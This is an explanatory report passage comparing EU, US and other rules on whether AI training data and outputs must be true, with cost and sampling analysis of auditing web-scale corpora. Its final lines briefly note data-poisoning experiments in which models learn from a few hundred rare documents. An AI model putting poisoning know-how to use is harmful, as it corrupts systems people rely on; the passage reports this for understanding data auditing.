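The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Article 53 requires their providers to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of their training content. The documentation must describe where the data came from, how the provider selected and filtered it, and any measures for detecting unsuitable sources or identifiable biases. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. None of these duties requires the data to be true, and a provider could meet the documentation duty even if it accurately recorded that it had never checked the data for factual errors.

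Both sets of rules apply when a company builds a high-risk system on a general-purpose model. Suppose a small firm fine-tunes a language model on 3,000 application files and sells it for hiring. The firm must comply with Article 10. The Act defines training data as the data developers use to fit a system's adjustable parameters, which on a literal reading includes the model's original web crawl. The firm has never seen that crawl and could not clean it. Limiting the duty to the 3,000 files would be workable, but it would exclude the data from which the system learned most of what it associates with names, schools and jobs. The phrase "to the best extent possible" allows a middle reading, in which the firm checks its own files, asks the model's provider for documentation and tests the finished system for bias it may have inherited.

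Article 10 was originally due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for hiring, from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027. For systems in regulated products such as medical devices and toys, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The legislators cited delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. They did not postpone Article 4a, so that developers could use sensitive data to prepare. The duties of general-purpose model providers also kept their original date and have applied since August 2025.

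The delay can have effects well beyond its 16 months, because systems already on sale get a further exemption. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date, it may keep selling that type and model as long as the design does not change significantly. A hiring system that goes on sale in November 2027 with all 600 wrong labels in its training data could therefore stay on the market for years without meeting Article 10. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

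The Omnibus also reduced the number of systems in scope. An AI component that only assists users or improves efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Machinery moved largely out of the Act and into its own regulation, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to that regulation by August 2028. In Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 2 of the Act excludes systems and models that serve only scientific research and development.

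### The missing standards

Article 10 contains no metrics. The Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to supply them. Their standards are voluntary, but once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply. According to *Standardised bias?*, the Commission told the organisations in its request to reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art" in reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

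Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, is drafting two standards for Article 10. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the draft on data sets, prEN 18284, would have developers measure how representative, relevant, complete and correct their data is. This wording is nearly that of Article 10(3), which uses "free of errors" instead of "correct". The draft on bias, prEN 18283, covers only bias that the provider or deployer did not intend, whether it comes from the data or from design choices such as the algorithm.

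For the retailer, correctness would presumably be the share of labels that match the correspondence, which was 97% in the sample. Completeness could be the share of required fields that are filled in, and representativeness could be measured by comparing past applicants with expected ones. The published description of prEN 18284 mentions metrics and a methodology but no pass marks. China's standard sets pass marks, but not for correctness.

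*CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* (Davenport, 2025), an outline of both drafts from June 2025, lists separate chapters for raw data and for annotations. Other chapters cover releasing, maintaining and retiring data sets, and keeping test data independent in meaning from training data, which presumably rules out a test made of reworded training examples. Davenport, who convened the working group, asked outsiders to help with measures of bias. The group had decided not to standardise the permission to use sensitive data, partly because nobody on the committee knew how to turn "strictly necessary" into a technical test.

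The work is well behind schedule. The Commission first set a deadline of April 2025 and then moved it to August 2026, according to a presentation by the Council of the EU. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC arranged for a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026 (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, CEN-CENELEC, 2025). Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) shows that both Article 10 standards were still in development in July 2026. The German standards body DIN lists a draft of the bias standard dated November 2026 on its project page, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its page for the data-set standard, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, listed no published draft in August.

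The draft of a related standard on quality management, EN 18286, failed its vote in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, yet the finished standard was published by July. If the data-set standard enters public consultation early in 2027 and moves as quickly, developers could have it before December 2027, though perhaps only by a few months. Until then they have general guidance, such as CEN-CENELEC's *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024), a technical report that connects European law with existing international standards on data.

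### Accuracy under data protection law

The GDPR has applied since 2018, whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". It also requires organisations to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct data that is inaccurate for the purposes for which they process it. The opening words seem to require a result, while the duty to correct plainly requires effort. Under Article 16, people can have inaccurate data about themselves corrected without undue delay and, depending on the purpose of the processing, have incomplete data completed.

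Personal data is any information, true or false, relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The GDPR therefore covers a blog post that wrongly reports a named dentist's conviction for fraud, but not a page with the wrong boiling point for ethanol or an outdated population figure. Web crawls contain a lot of material about people, so the accuracy principle applies to pre-training data that Article 10 does not cover, but it would not require a corpus to be accurate about chemistry or history.

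Purpose matters here as much as in the AI Act. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice explained that wrong answers in an examination script are not inaccurate data, because the script exists to show what the candidate knew. A language-model developer can similarly argue that the purpose of pre-training is to learn how people write, and that a false blog post serves that purpose as well as a true one.

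European regulators have accepted part of this argument. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, set up a taskforce on ChatGPT that published its preliminary views in May 2024. The taskforce distinguished the system's input data from its output and noted that the purpose of the processing is to train ChatGPT, not necessarily to provide factually accurate information. But it insisted that the accuracy principle still applies, because users are likely to take the answers as accurate, including answers about individuals. It said that OpenAI should tell users that answers may be biased or invented, but that such warnings are not enough to comply, and it did not specify what would be.

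The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, put more weight on the training data. In its June 2024 guidance on generative AI, it told those institutions to verify the structure and content of training data sets, including sets from third parties, and to monitor what the model produces. An institution can verify a few thousand documents of its own, but for a commercial model it would normally have only the documentation that the provider chose to share.

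Correcting a trained model is also much harder than correcting a patient database, where a clerk can change one field. What a language model learned about the dentist is spread across its parameters along with everything else it learned. The developer can delete the blog post before training the next model, or add a filter that stops the current one from discussing her. The filter suppresses the false statement without replacing it with a true one, and it may also block answers about other people with the same name. The taskforce observed that OpenAI suggested erasure to users where correction was not technically feasible. Erasure and correction are separate rights under the GDPR, so offering erasure does not obviously satisfy a request for correction.

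Authorities have also differed on whether a model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a large language model stores none, so people can exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not over the model. In December 2024 the Board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that authorities must judge each case by how likely someone is to extract the data or obtain it by querying the model. The Board had been asked about anonymity and the lawfulness of training, and it did not explain how a developer would correct a model that is not anonymous.

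## What do the United States and other countries require?

The United States has no general federal rule requiring training data to be true. Its federal rules concern what AI systems produce, and so far they bind only companies that sell to the government. They began with Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed in July 2025. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, proposed a policy for products sold to everyone. Under that policy, a company that secretly steers a model away from accurate answers could be liable for deception.

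### Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality

The order sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the large language models that federal agencies buy. Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), memorandum M-26-04, contains the text of both and the government's instructions for applying the order. The first principle, truth-seeking, requires a model to be truthful when a user wants facts or analysis. The model must give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers unless the user prompted them or can readily see them.

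All four documents from the earlier example could stay in the training data under these principles. A chatbot trained on the forum post complies if it answers that the massacre took place. It can use the 2015 population figure if it gives the date. It can also invent a harbour fire for a user who wants a story, because truth-seeking covers only requests for facts or analysis. China's Article 7 has no such limit and applies "truth" to the training data as a whole, including novels.

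Read literally, the first principle sets a standard for results. A model "shall be truthful", so one wrong date would be a breach, and every current model gets some dates wrong. The second principle mostly concerns intention. If a model leans to one side because the web pages it was trained on did, and nobody at the company wanted this, the developer has not intentionally encoded anything, although an agency could still object that the model isn't a neutral tool. Many real cases will be harder to classify. If a company's raters prefer answers with a certain slant and the company trains on their ratings, it is debatable whether anyone encoded the slant on purpose.

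Under the exception for judgments that users can readily see, a developer that publishes an instruction to its model can apparently keep a judgment that it would have to remove if the instruction were secret.

### What vendors have to disclose

The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies. Its director, Russell Vought, issued memorandum M-26-04 on 11 December 2025. Since then, every request for bids on a language model has had to include contract terms on the two principles. Agencies should also add these terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules and give staff a way to report answers that violate the principles.

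The memorandum exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them too. It also does not cover AI that a contractor uses for its own administration. Agencies do not have to apply the contract requirements to a model under a free open-source licence, because there may be no vendor to sign a contract, but they should check the model against the principles before using it.

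For every purchase, an agency must request an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guides for users, and a way to report biased or untruthful answers. A model card typically outlines the training process, the known risks and the scores on standard tests. Large developers already publish most of this material, so meeting this minimum takes them little extra work. Agencies also learn little from it about whether the training data is accurate.

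An agency may request more information, depending on how it plans to use the model. The first item it may request is a description of what the developer did during pre-training and later stages of training that affects the "factuality and grounding" of the output. (A grounded answer rests on identifiable sources.) This is the closest Vought's memorandum comes to a rule about training data, but it only requires developers to describe what they did, and only if the agency asks. A developer could report that it selected web pages with an educational filter, or that it did nothing to make its data more accurate, and the agency would then have to decide whether that mattered.

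The longer list also includes:

- the instructions that the developer gives the model, especially for questions on which reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation
- the kinds of answers that safety filters block
- the results and methods of the vendor's bias tests, and its scores on tests of honesty and accuracy
- features that make the model cite its sources
- any changes that a reseller made to the developer's model
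- training that took place outside the United States, and changes made to comply with another government's rules

The last item connects this system to the Chinese and European ones. An American agency could find out, by asking, whether a company had adjusted its model to pass China's tests on core socialist values, or whether a developer had rebalanced a hiring system's data to satisfy the EU's Article 10. The memorandum doesn't classify either change as a violation. The agency would have to decide whether reducing a bias improves accuracy or is an ideological judgment, and the memorandum contains no test for this.

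Agencies depend heavily on what developers choose to share. They should avoid making vendors hand over sensitive technical data, such as a model's weights (its internal numbers). They often buy through resellers or other software firms, which may know little about how the model was trained, so the memorandum lets agencies adapt their requests. It also allows for differences in purpose, such as a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, where truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality.

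The sanctions are milder than the order's strict wording suggests. Agencies should state in the contract which requirements are material to eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. A vendor that cooperates is therefore in no immediate danger of losing the contract because its model gives a wrong answer.

The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027, two years after its date, unless the budget director decides otherwise. That is nine days after the EU's Article 10 is due to start applying to hiring systems. The expiry clause does not cover the executive order, but without the memorandum, agencies would have the order's two broad principles and no common method for applying them.

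### The principles as contract terms

The Department of Energy has turned the principles into a standard contract clause dated April 2026. The clause is attached to *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), the department's 8 May letter to its contracting officers. The letter covers purchases in which AI is a predominant part. Ordinary office software with some AI in it may be exempt. The management and operating contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories are exempt for now, because the department found it complicated to apply the policy to research.

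The clause defines a truth-seeking system as one "oriented toward" factual, grounded and accurate output, with documented limitations. This is much weaker than "shall be truthful". The contractor warrants that it used "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual answers, including curated data sources, suitable tests and safeguards against hallucination.

The American purchasing rules come closest to a requirement on training data in the words "curated data sources," which the clause does not define. In the ordinary sense, selecting which pages to keep from a web crawl counts as curating it, and the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters both do that without checking any facts. A stricter reader might take the term to mean sources such as encyclopedias, journals and official statistics. Even then, a developer could arguably meet the warranty by adding one good reference collection to an ordinary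 crawl, because the warranty covers the use of curated sources and does not exclude others.

If the government reports repeated or systemic inaccuracies in uses that matter to it, the contractor must take reasonable steps to correct them at its own expense. These may include new settings, further training or better documentation, on a timetable that both sides agree on. The department would probably have no claim under this paragraph if a chatbot misstated a radiation limit once in a thousand answers. If the chatbot got the limit wrong in a third of its answers, the contractor would have to act, but it might only have to make a reasonable attempt to fix the problem.

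The wording on neutrality is stricter because it requires a result. The contractor "will ensure" that default answers do not promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology or viewpoint. It must also run documented tests, including, where feasible, pairs of prompts that differ only in a detail such as the party they mention. The clause implements an order against "woke AI", but the tests must look for demographic bias as well as political bias, so contractors must check whether their systems treat groups of people differently. If the government finds material, systematic bias, the contractor must correct it for free.

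Truth and neutrality can conflict under this wording. For example, denying a well-documented massacre is a viewpoint, and a correct answer puts it at a disadvantage. The executive order largely avoids this problem because it applies only to answers manipulated in favour of an ideological dogma. A sensible contracting officer would surely read the clause the same way. A neutral answer will be harder to identify when the evidence is mixed.

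A contractor that materially breaches the clause first receives written notice and time to submit and carry out a plan. If it fails, the department may withhold payment for the affected work, suspend some of the system's functions, record the failure in the contractor's performance evaluation or terminate the contract. The contractor must also verify annually that the system still complies. It must give advance notice of significant changes in training data sources, as far as it knows of them and may disclose them.

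All of this applies to subcontractors at every level. A small firm that builds a document search tool on a commercial model has to warrant how the whole system was developed, including pre-training it never saw. The firm that fine-tunes a hiring system faces much the same problem under Article 10 of the EU's AI Act. The clause limits the small firm's description of the data to what is "reasonably knowable", but the warranty has no such limit. The small firm will probably ask the developer for assurances and pass them on.

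The Department of Energy also tells its contracting officers to include minimum accuracy thresholds and a description of the data's origins in their requests for bids, but lets them set the thresholds. An officer buying a tool for searching maintenance records could require 95% correct answers on 500 questions whose answers the department already knows. That would be a result standard for output, and a reasonable one, because the buyer knows what the tool is for and can check the answers.

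The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, has its own clause. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was meant to cover all contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), which represents contractors, objected that GSA had not defined that term. It also commented on how the draft treated the unbiased AI principles and government evaluations.

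A second draft in June covered only large language models. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), it protected trade secrets from the documentation duties and required GSA to give contractors written notice and a chance to correct problems before terminating a contract for cause. In August, Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies still had major objections, including to the "unbiased AI principles".

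GSA issued the clause around the start of October as a deviation from its existing regulations, which let it use the new language before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) gives 19 October as the effective date and notes that GSA made some of the changes industry groups had requested. M-26-04 binds GSA as well as the Energy Department, so GSA's own purchases of language models need contract terms on the two principles regardless of what the clause requires.

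### Hidden steering as deception

The FTC's proposal would apply even to companies that do not sell to the government. It comes from a second order, Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, in which Trump directed the agency to address state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models". The FTC voted 2–0 to publish a draft, announced it on 1 July 2026 and accepted comments until 31 July.

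Its legal basis is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the agency must normally show a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. Two law firm analyses, Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) and Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, explain how the FTC applies this test to AI. The FTC argues that when companies market their systems as tools for solving problems, they represent explicitly or implicitly that the systems give the best output reasonably achievable with current technology. Consumers therefore expect accuracy unless a company tells them otherwise. A company that deliberately steers its system towards some other goal without disclosing this is likely to be deceiving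 them.

The motive for changing a model's answers makes no difference. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the examples include changing answers to advance an ideology, respond to political or public pressure, or avoid liability under a state law. By the same logic, the theory should cover changes made to meet a foreign government's demands. A fairly clear case would be a company that trained a model to avoid discussing the killings in Beijing in June 1989 and sold it to Americans without disclosing this.

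The proposal does not treat hallucinations as deceptive in themselves, because they result from the limits of the technology, but a company could still be liable for misrepresenting how often they occur. The proposal is therefore very different from a duty to be accurate. If a chatbot gets a fifth of its historical dates wrong because its developer was careless, the proposal gives the FTC little to pursue as long as the company is open about the error rate. The FTC's theory is aimed at cases such as a chatbot that gets nearly everything right but has secret instructions to play down one episode.

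A company may pursue other goals if it discloses this clearly enough to change what users expect. According to Arnold & Porter, a sentence buried in the terms of service may not be enough, nor may a single notice that later advertising contradicts. The usual warning that a chatbot can make mistakes would presumably not be enough either, because it discloses the risk of errors but not any steering. It is less clear what would happen to a developer that publishes a long statement of how its model should behave, as Anthropic does with its constitution, because the steering is disclosed but few users will have read the document.

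Like the purchasing rules, the FTC's proposal imposes no duty to make training data accurate. It covers training only as one way of steering a model. One of the FTC's examples is a company that "surreptitiously" trains a model to correct what the developer regards as historical injustices in the facts. A developer can leave any number of false web pages in its corpus without violating the proposed policy.

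At the end of August, the official record, the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), still described the document as proposed, and no final version seems to have appeared since. Even a final version would have limited force, because a policy statement is normally the least binding guidance an agency can issue, according to *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), a note by the law firm BCLP. The FTC would still have to prove each element of deception in an actual case.

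### Colorado's law and the claim of preemption

Colorado is the FTC's main example of a state that pressures companies to change their models' answers. In 2024 it became the first state to pass a comprehensive AI law, which created a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination by high-risk systems. The law never took effect. It was due to start on 30 June 2026, but *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189.

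Colorado's new law covers automated technology that materially influences "consequential decisions" about people, such as decisions on jobs or education. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the law emphasises transparency, documentation and consumers' rights, and drops the previous law's duty to prevent discrimination. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Colorado's attorney general has proposed detailed rules, and Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups want him to reconsider them, partly because they would have little time to comply.

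The FTC wrote its proposal after this change but maintains that the problem remains. The new law may still make an AI company liable when a customer uses its product in a discriminatory way. A company worried about such claims might adjust its model so that its results differ less between groups. If it did so without adequately disclosing this, the FTC would regard it as deceiving users, and compliance with state law would be no defence. The FTC (2026) concludes in its announcement of the proposal that such a law is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme.

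Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. It can be implied where a company cannot obey both laws, or where the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one. The first ground is hard to reconcile with the FTC's own proposal. If a company may steer its model once it has clearly disclosed this, it can obey both laws by complying with Colorado's and telling its users so, a route Steptoe identifies. The FTC has a better argument on the second ground. Arnold & Porter suggest it could argue that state laws pressure developers into changes that are difficult to explain fully to users, and so make hidden distortion more common. The FTC's opinion would not settle the question, which a court would have to decide.

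### The debate over the proposal

The strongest argument for the proposal is that users cannot detect steering themselves. Someone who asks ten questions about a war sees ten fluent answers and cannot tell that the developer trained the model to slant three of them. The FTC cites an AI developer's finding that consumers accept output without further checks over 90% of the time. That figure is evidence of how much people rely on these systems, but not of what companies promised them. Disclosure is also a mild remedy, since a company could still build a conservative, socialist or religious chatbot if it was open about doing so.

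Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, agrees that AI products have no exemption from Section 5. He cites earlier FTC cases against companies that misrepresented what their AI could do, such as DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer". But he objects to the FTC inferring a promise of accuracy from general marketing, which he argues departs from the agency's own policy statement on deception, published in 1984. General marketing is harder to test than a specific claim such as "98% accurate", because a phrase like "helpful assistant" implies little that is definite about how a product will explain the causes of a war.

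In *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, Fentonmiller (2026) notes that the proposal identifies no false advertisement or deceived consumer. He also raises the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court held that video games receive full protection, although they are interactive software sold for profit. If developers' choices about a chatbot's answers are similarly protected, the government cannot punish developers for answers it dislikes. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026), from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, says that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth".

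The FTC would probably answer that the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial statements, and that it is policing only those. This argument is strong where a company has made a clear factual claim about its product, but weaker where the only evidence of deception is that the model's answers lean in a direction the agency considers ideological. The ACLU (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that some uses of AI models are protected speech or editorial activity and others are not. A chatbot's essay on immigration is plausibly protected, unlike a score that ranks loan applicants. Colorado's law mostly covers uses like the loan score, so a free-speech defence may be weakest in the cases that prompted the proposal.

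These objections are weaker against the purchasing rules, because the government is a customer there and may specify what it wants. A vendor can decline the contract, or sell agencies a differently configured version of its model without changing the public one.

Arnold & Porter expects companies to argue that the proposal does not clearly define "accuracy". ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) objects that the FTC misunderstands both how developers build AI systems and what "accurate" means. The proposal can be read as assuming that a model is truthful until somebody interferes with it. But a model fresh from pre-training continues any text in the same style, even if the text denies a massacre. Developers steer it heavily in fine-tuning to make it answer questions at all, and some of that steering is meant to make it more truthful. The FTC can fairly reply that it objects only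 to steering away from what users want, but it then needs a way to distinguish that from other steering.

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations also urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal. One argument against the FTC's position is that correcting bias can make a system more accurate. In a simplified version of the hiring example, half of 1,000 applicants are over 55, and half of each age group are qualified. The manager wrongly marked 150 of the 250 qualified older applicants as unsuitable. A system that copied his decisions perfectly would be wrong about those 150 people, or 15% of all applicants. If the developer corrects the labels, both the errors and the age gap disappear. In a case like this, the FTC is wrong to contrast accuracy with fairness.

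In other cases the contrast is real. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and 900 from one and 800 from the other would repay. A perfect system approves exactly those 1,700 people. If the lender is under pressure to approve 850 from each group, it has to reject 50 people who would repay and approve 50 who would not, which is 100 errors among 2,000 applicants. A society might choose to accept those errors, perhaps because past discrimination helped cause the difference in repayment, but they are still prediction errors.

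So whether a correction improves accuracy depends on whether the gap is in the records or in the facts they describe. Finding out usually requires evidence from outside the data set, such as job performance or repayment histories for people the old system rejected. The FTC assumes the facts are already right when it refers to correcting "historical injustices" in them, but in the hiring example they aren't.

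### How the regimes compare

South Korea and India regulate the same questions more lightly. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires operators of high-impact systems to be able to explain their results and give an overview of the training data, as far as technically feasible. The duty to describe the data applies whatever its quality. In March 2024 India's IT ministry issued an advisory on AI output, telling online platforms to ensure that their models did not permit bias or discrimination or threaten the integrity of elections, and to label unreliable models as possibly fallible. The advisory had less force than a statute and set no test for bias.

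China and the EU both first proposed requiring training data to meet a standard, but the rules they adopted require only an effort to meet it. A similar change came after adoption in the United States, where the executive order still requires models to be truthful but the Energy Department's contracts require only reasonable processes.

| Regime | Data or output duty | Result or effort | Who is bound | Who judges truth | Sanction |
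|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: Interim Measures and standards | Both | Effort for accuracy; pass marks for prohibited content | Providers of generative AI services to the mainland public | The provider's checkers and an assessor, then the regulator | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service |
| EU: AI Act, Article 10 | Data | Effort, with error-free data as the target | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | The provider, then national authorities and courts | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
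| EU: GDPR accuracy principle | Both, for personal data only | Mixed: data must be accurate, but the duty to correct it is one of reasonable steps | Organisations that decide how and why to process personal data | Data protection authorities and courts | Fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| US: federal purchasing rules | Output, with disclosures about training | Result in the order; in the Energy clause, effort for truth and result for neutrality | Vendors of language models to federal agencies | The agency that buys the model | Withheld payment, termination of the contract |
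| US: FTC proposal (not final) | Output | Neither: a ban on undisclosed steering, with no duty to avoid honest errors | Companies that market AI systems | The FTC, then courts | FTC orders, with penalties for breaching them |

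## Can anyone check whether a web-scale corpus is true?

China's standards and the EU's AI Act both leave the first check of training data to the developer. Nobody can check every statement in a corpus of billions of documents. For the price of a few salaries, a developer can check a sample and estimate what share of the documents contain false statements. But the estimate doesn't identify those documents, and the sample will almost certainly miss a falsehood that appears in only a few hundred documents.

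### The cost of reading everything

The makers of open collections publish their sizes. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion crawled pages for Olmo 3. Simple filters removed 85% of them, and removing copies cut the rest by three quarters. When several pages were nearly identical, the team kept the one crawled most recently, which may have improved accuracy by accident. If a town had changed only the population figure on its page, the team would have kept the newer figure.

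*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), from the company Essential AI, describes a larger English collection. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) covers almost 200 languages and also gives figures for FineWeb, a widely used web corpus.

| Collection | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, training mix | 3.9 billion | 5.9 trillion |
| Olmo 3, full pool | 10 billion | 9.3 trillion |
| FineWeb, English part | 24 billion | 17 trillion |
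| Essential-Web | 23.6 billion | 24 trillion |
| HPLT 3.0 | 29 billion | 30 trillion |

If people spent two minutes on each of 10 billion documents, the work would take 333 million hours, or about 167,000 person-years. At $15 an hour, wages would total $5 billion, which the largest AI companies could conceivably pay. But the average document in the Olmo 3 pool has about 930 tokens, or roughly 700 words, so two minutes is barely enough to read it and leaves no time to look anything up. If each document contains 20 checkable statements and each statement takes five minutes to verify, the work would take more than 8 million person-years.

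In practice, people look at very few documents. For HPLT 3.0, speakers of 23 languages inspected an average of 348 documents per language, about 8,000 out of 29 billion. They looked for pornography, leftover menus and other debris, unnatural text and the wrong language, but the project did not ask them whether the texts were true. Even on these simpler questions, they sometimes disagreed widely. One Czech reader marked 34% of the texts as unnatural, while another marked 1%.

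### What a sample of 4,000 can show

China's standard GB/T 45654 requires a manual check of at least 4,000 random items, at least 96% of which must be free of the standard's listed risks. This does not test whether the items are true, but the statistics are the same for any kind of fault.

If 4% of a corpus is faulty, a random sample of 4,000 documents will nearly always give an estimate between 3.4% and 4.6%. A sample that size works about as well for 10 billion documents as for 10 million. A test that passes a corpus when at most 4% of the sample is faulty also separates better corpora from worse ones fairly reliably. A corpus with 3.5% faulty documents passes about 96 times in 100, and one with 4.5% passes about 7 times.

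The same method would work for truth. Checking 20 statements in each of 4,000 documents, at five minutes per statement, would take a little over three person-years. A Chinese provider could carry out the "truthfulness assessment" that GB/T 45652 requires and report the share of statements found false, if its checkers could agree on what counts as false. A regulator would learn much more from that figure than from a log recording that an assessment took place.

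Sampling can't clean the corpus. If 4% of 10 billion documents are faulty, that is 400 million documents, and the checkers will have found about 160 of them. Rare content will probably not appear in the sample at all, as the table shows for a corpus of this size.

| How common the content is | Documents containing it | Chance that a sample of 4,000 includes any | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
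| 1 in 1,000 | 10 million | 98% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 4% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 40 million | 250 | 0.01% | 120 million |

Reading 120 million documents at two minutes each would take 2,000 person-years, and a reader who reached one of the 250 would still have to notice something was wrong with it.

*Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern in real corpora. The researchers looked for traces of pornography, gambling and other spam in 11 open collections of Chinese text. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, joins characters that often occur together, so a gambling site's slogan can become a single token. The researchers ran web searches on these tokens, and a language model used the results to sort them into categories. When the researchers sampled only 0.25% of the text, they estimated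 each category's share with a relative error of about 4%, but they missed 23% of the distinct tokens that a full count found.

Among tokens with at least three Chinese characters, the polluted share ranged from 0.5% in the cleanest collection to 83% in the Chinese part of OSCAR, a multilingual web corpus. Shares of tokens are not directly comparable with shares of documents, but pornography is one of China's listed risks, and OSCAR's Chinese text would very probably fail the 5% limit for a source. In the Chinese part of Common Crawl, the polluted share rose from 38% in the 2025 snapshot to 80% in the 2026 one, so a provider can't rely on last year's test.

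This kind of audit detects spam by counting unusual tokens that recur in it, so it would miss a wrong date or a false medical claim written in ordinary words.

### When software does the checking

The result of the Chinese standard's software check, which has a 98% pass mark, depends on both the data and the accuracy of the software. Suppose that 3,500 of every 100,000 items violate the rules, and that a classifier finds half of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It flags 1,750 real violations and about 97 harmless items. The data pass with a measured clean rate of 98.15%, although only 96.5% of the items are actually clean.

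Suppose another provider has the same data but a classifier that finds 90% of the violations. Its measured rate is 96.75%, so the provider fails. A company that wants to pass therefore has a reason to keep the weaker classifier. The manual check limits how many violations a weak classifier can miss, since people would notice if the true rate fell well below 96%.

A provider can also use the same classifier to filter the data and to check it later. The standard requires filtering before training and suggests classifiers for both steps, and its clause on the check does not require a different one. If the provider deletes everything the classifier flags and then runs the classifier again, the measured clean rate will be 100%, no matter how much the classifier missed.

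Essential AI tried something closer to a check for truth. It labeled all 23.6 billion documents in Essential-Web for topic, format and other traits, including "technical correctness" on a scale from flawed to exceptionally correct. A small model with 0.5 billion parameters did this in about a week on 512 chips, using 90,000 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $180,000, so labeling an entire web-scale corpus is affordable. The larger model used to train the small one would have taken roughly 50 times as long.

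The accuracy of the labels is harder to establish. Essential AI measured how closely three large models agreed with two reference models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On a random set of pages, the models scored 0.88 to 0.92 for broad topic but only 0.52 to 0.60 for technical correctness. The small model scored higher on correctness, at 0.72, but this too measures only agreement with other models. Six people also labeled 1,150 documents for the project in four categories, but correctness was not one of them.

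The small model also labels each page from its text alone. It can detect a faulty proof or a sentence that contradicts the one before, but it can't check a town's population against an outside source. Its labels probably measure how competent a page looks, which is related to truth but easy to imitate.

### Why a few hundred documents matter

Experiments on data poisoning show that models also learn from rare documents, so missing even 250 documents out of 10 billion could be harmful.

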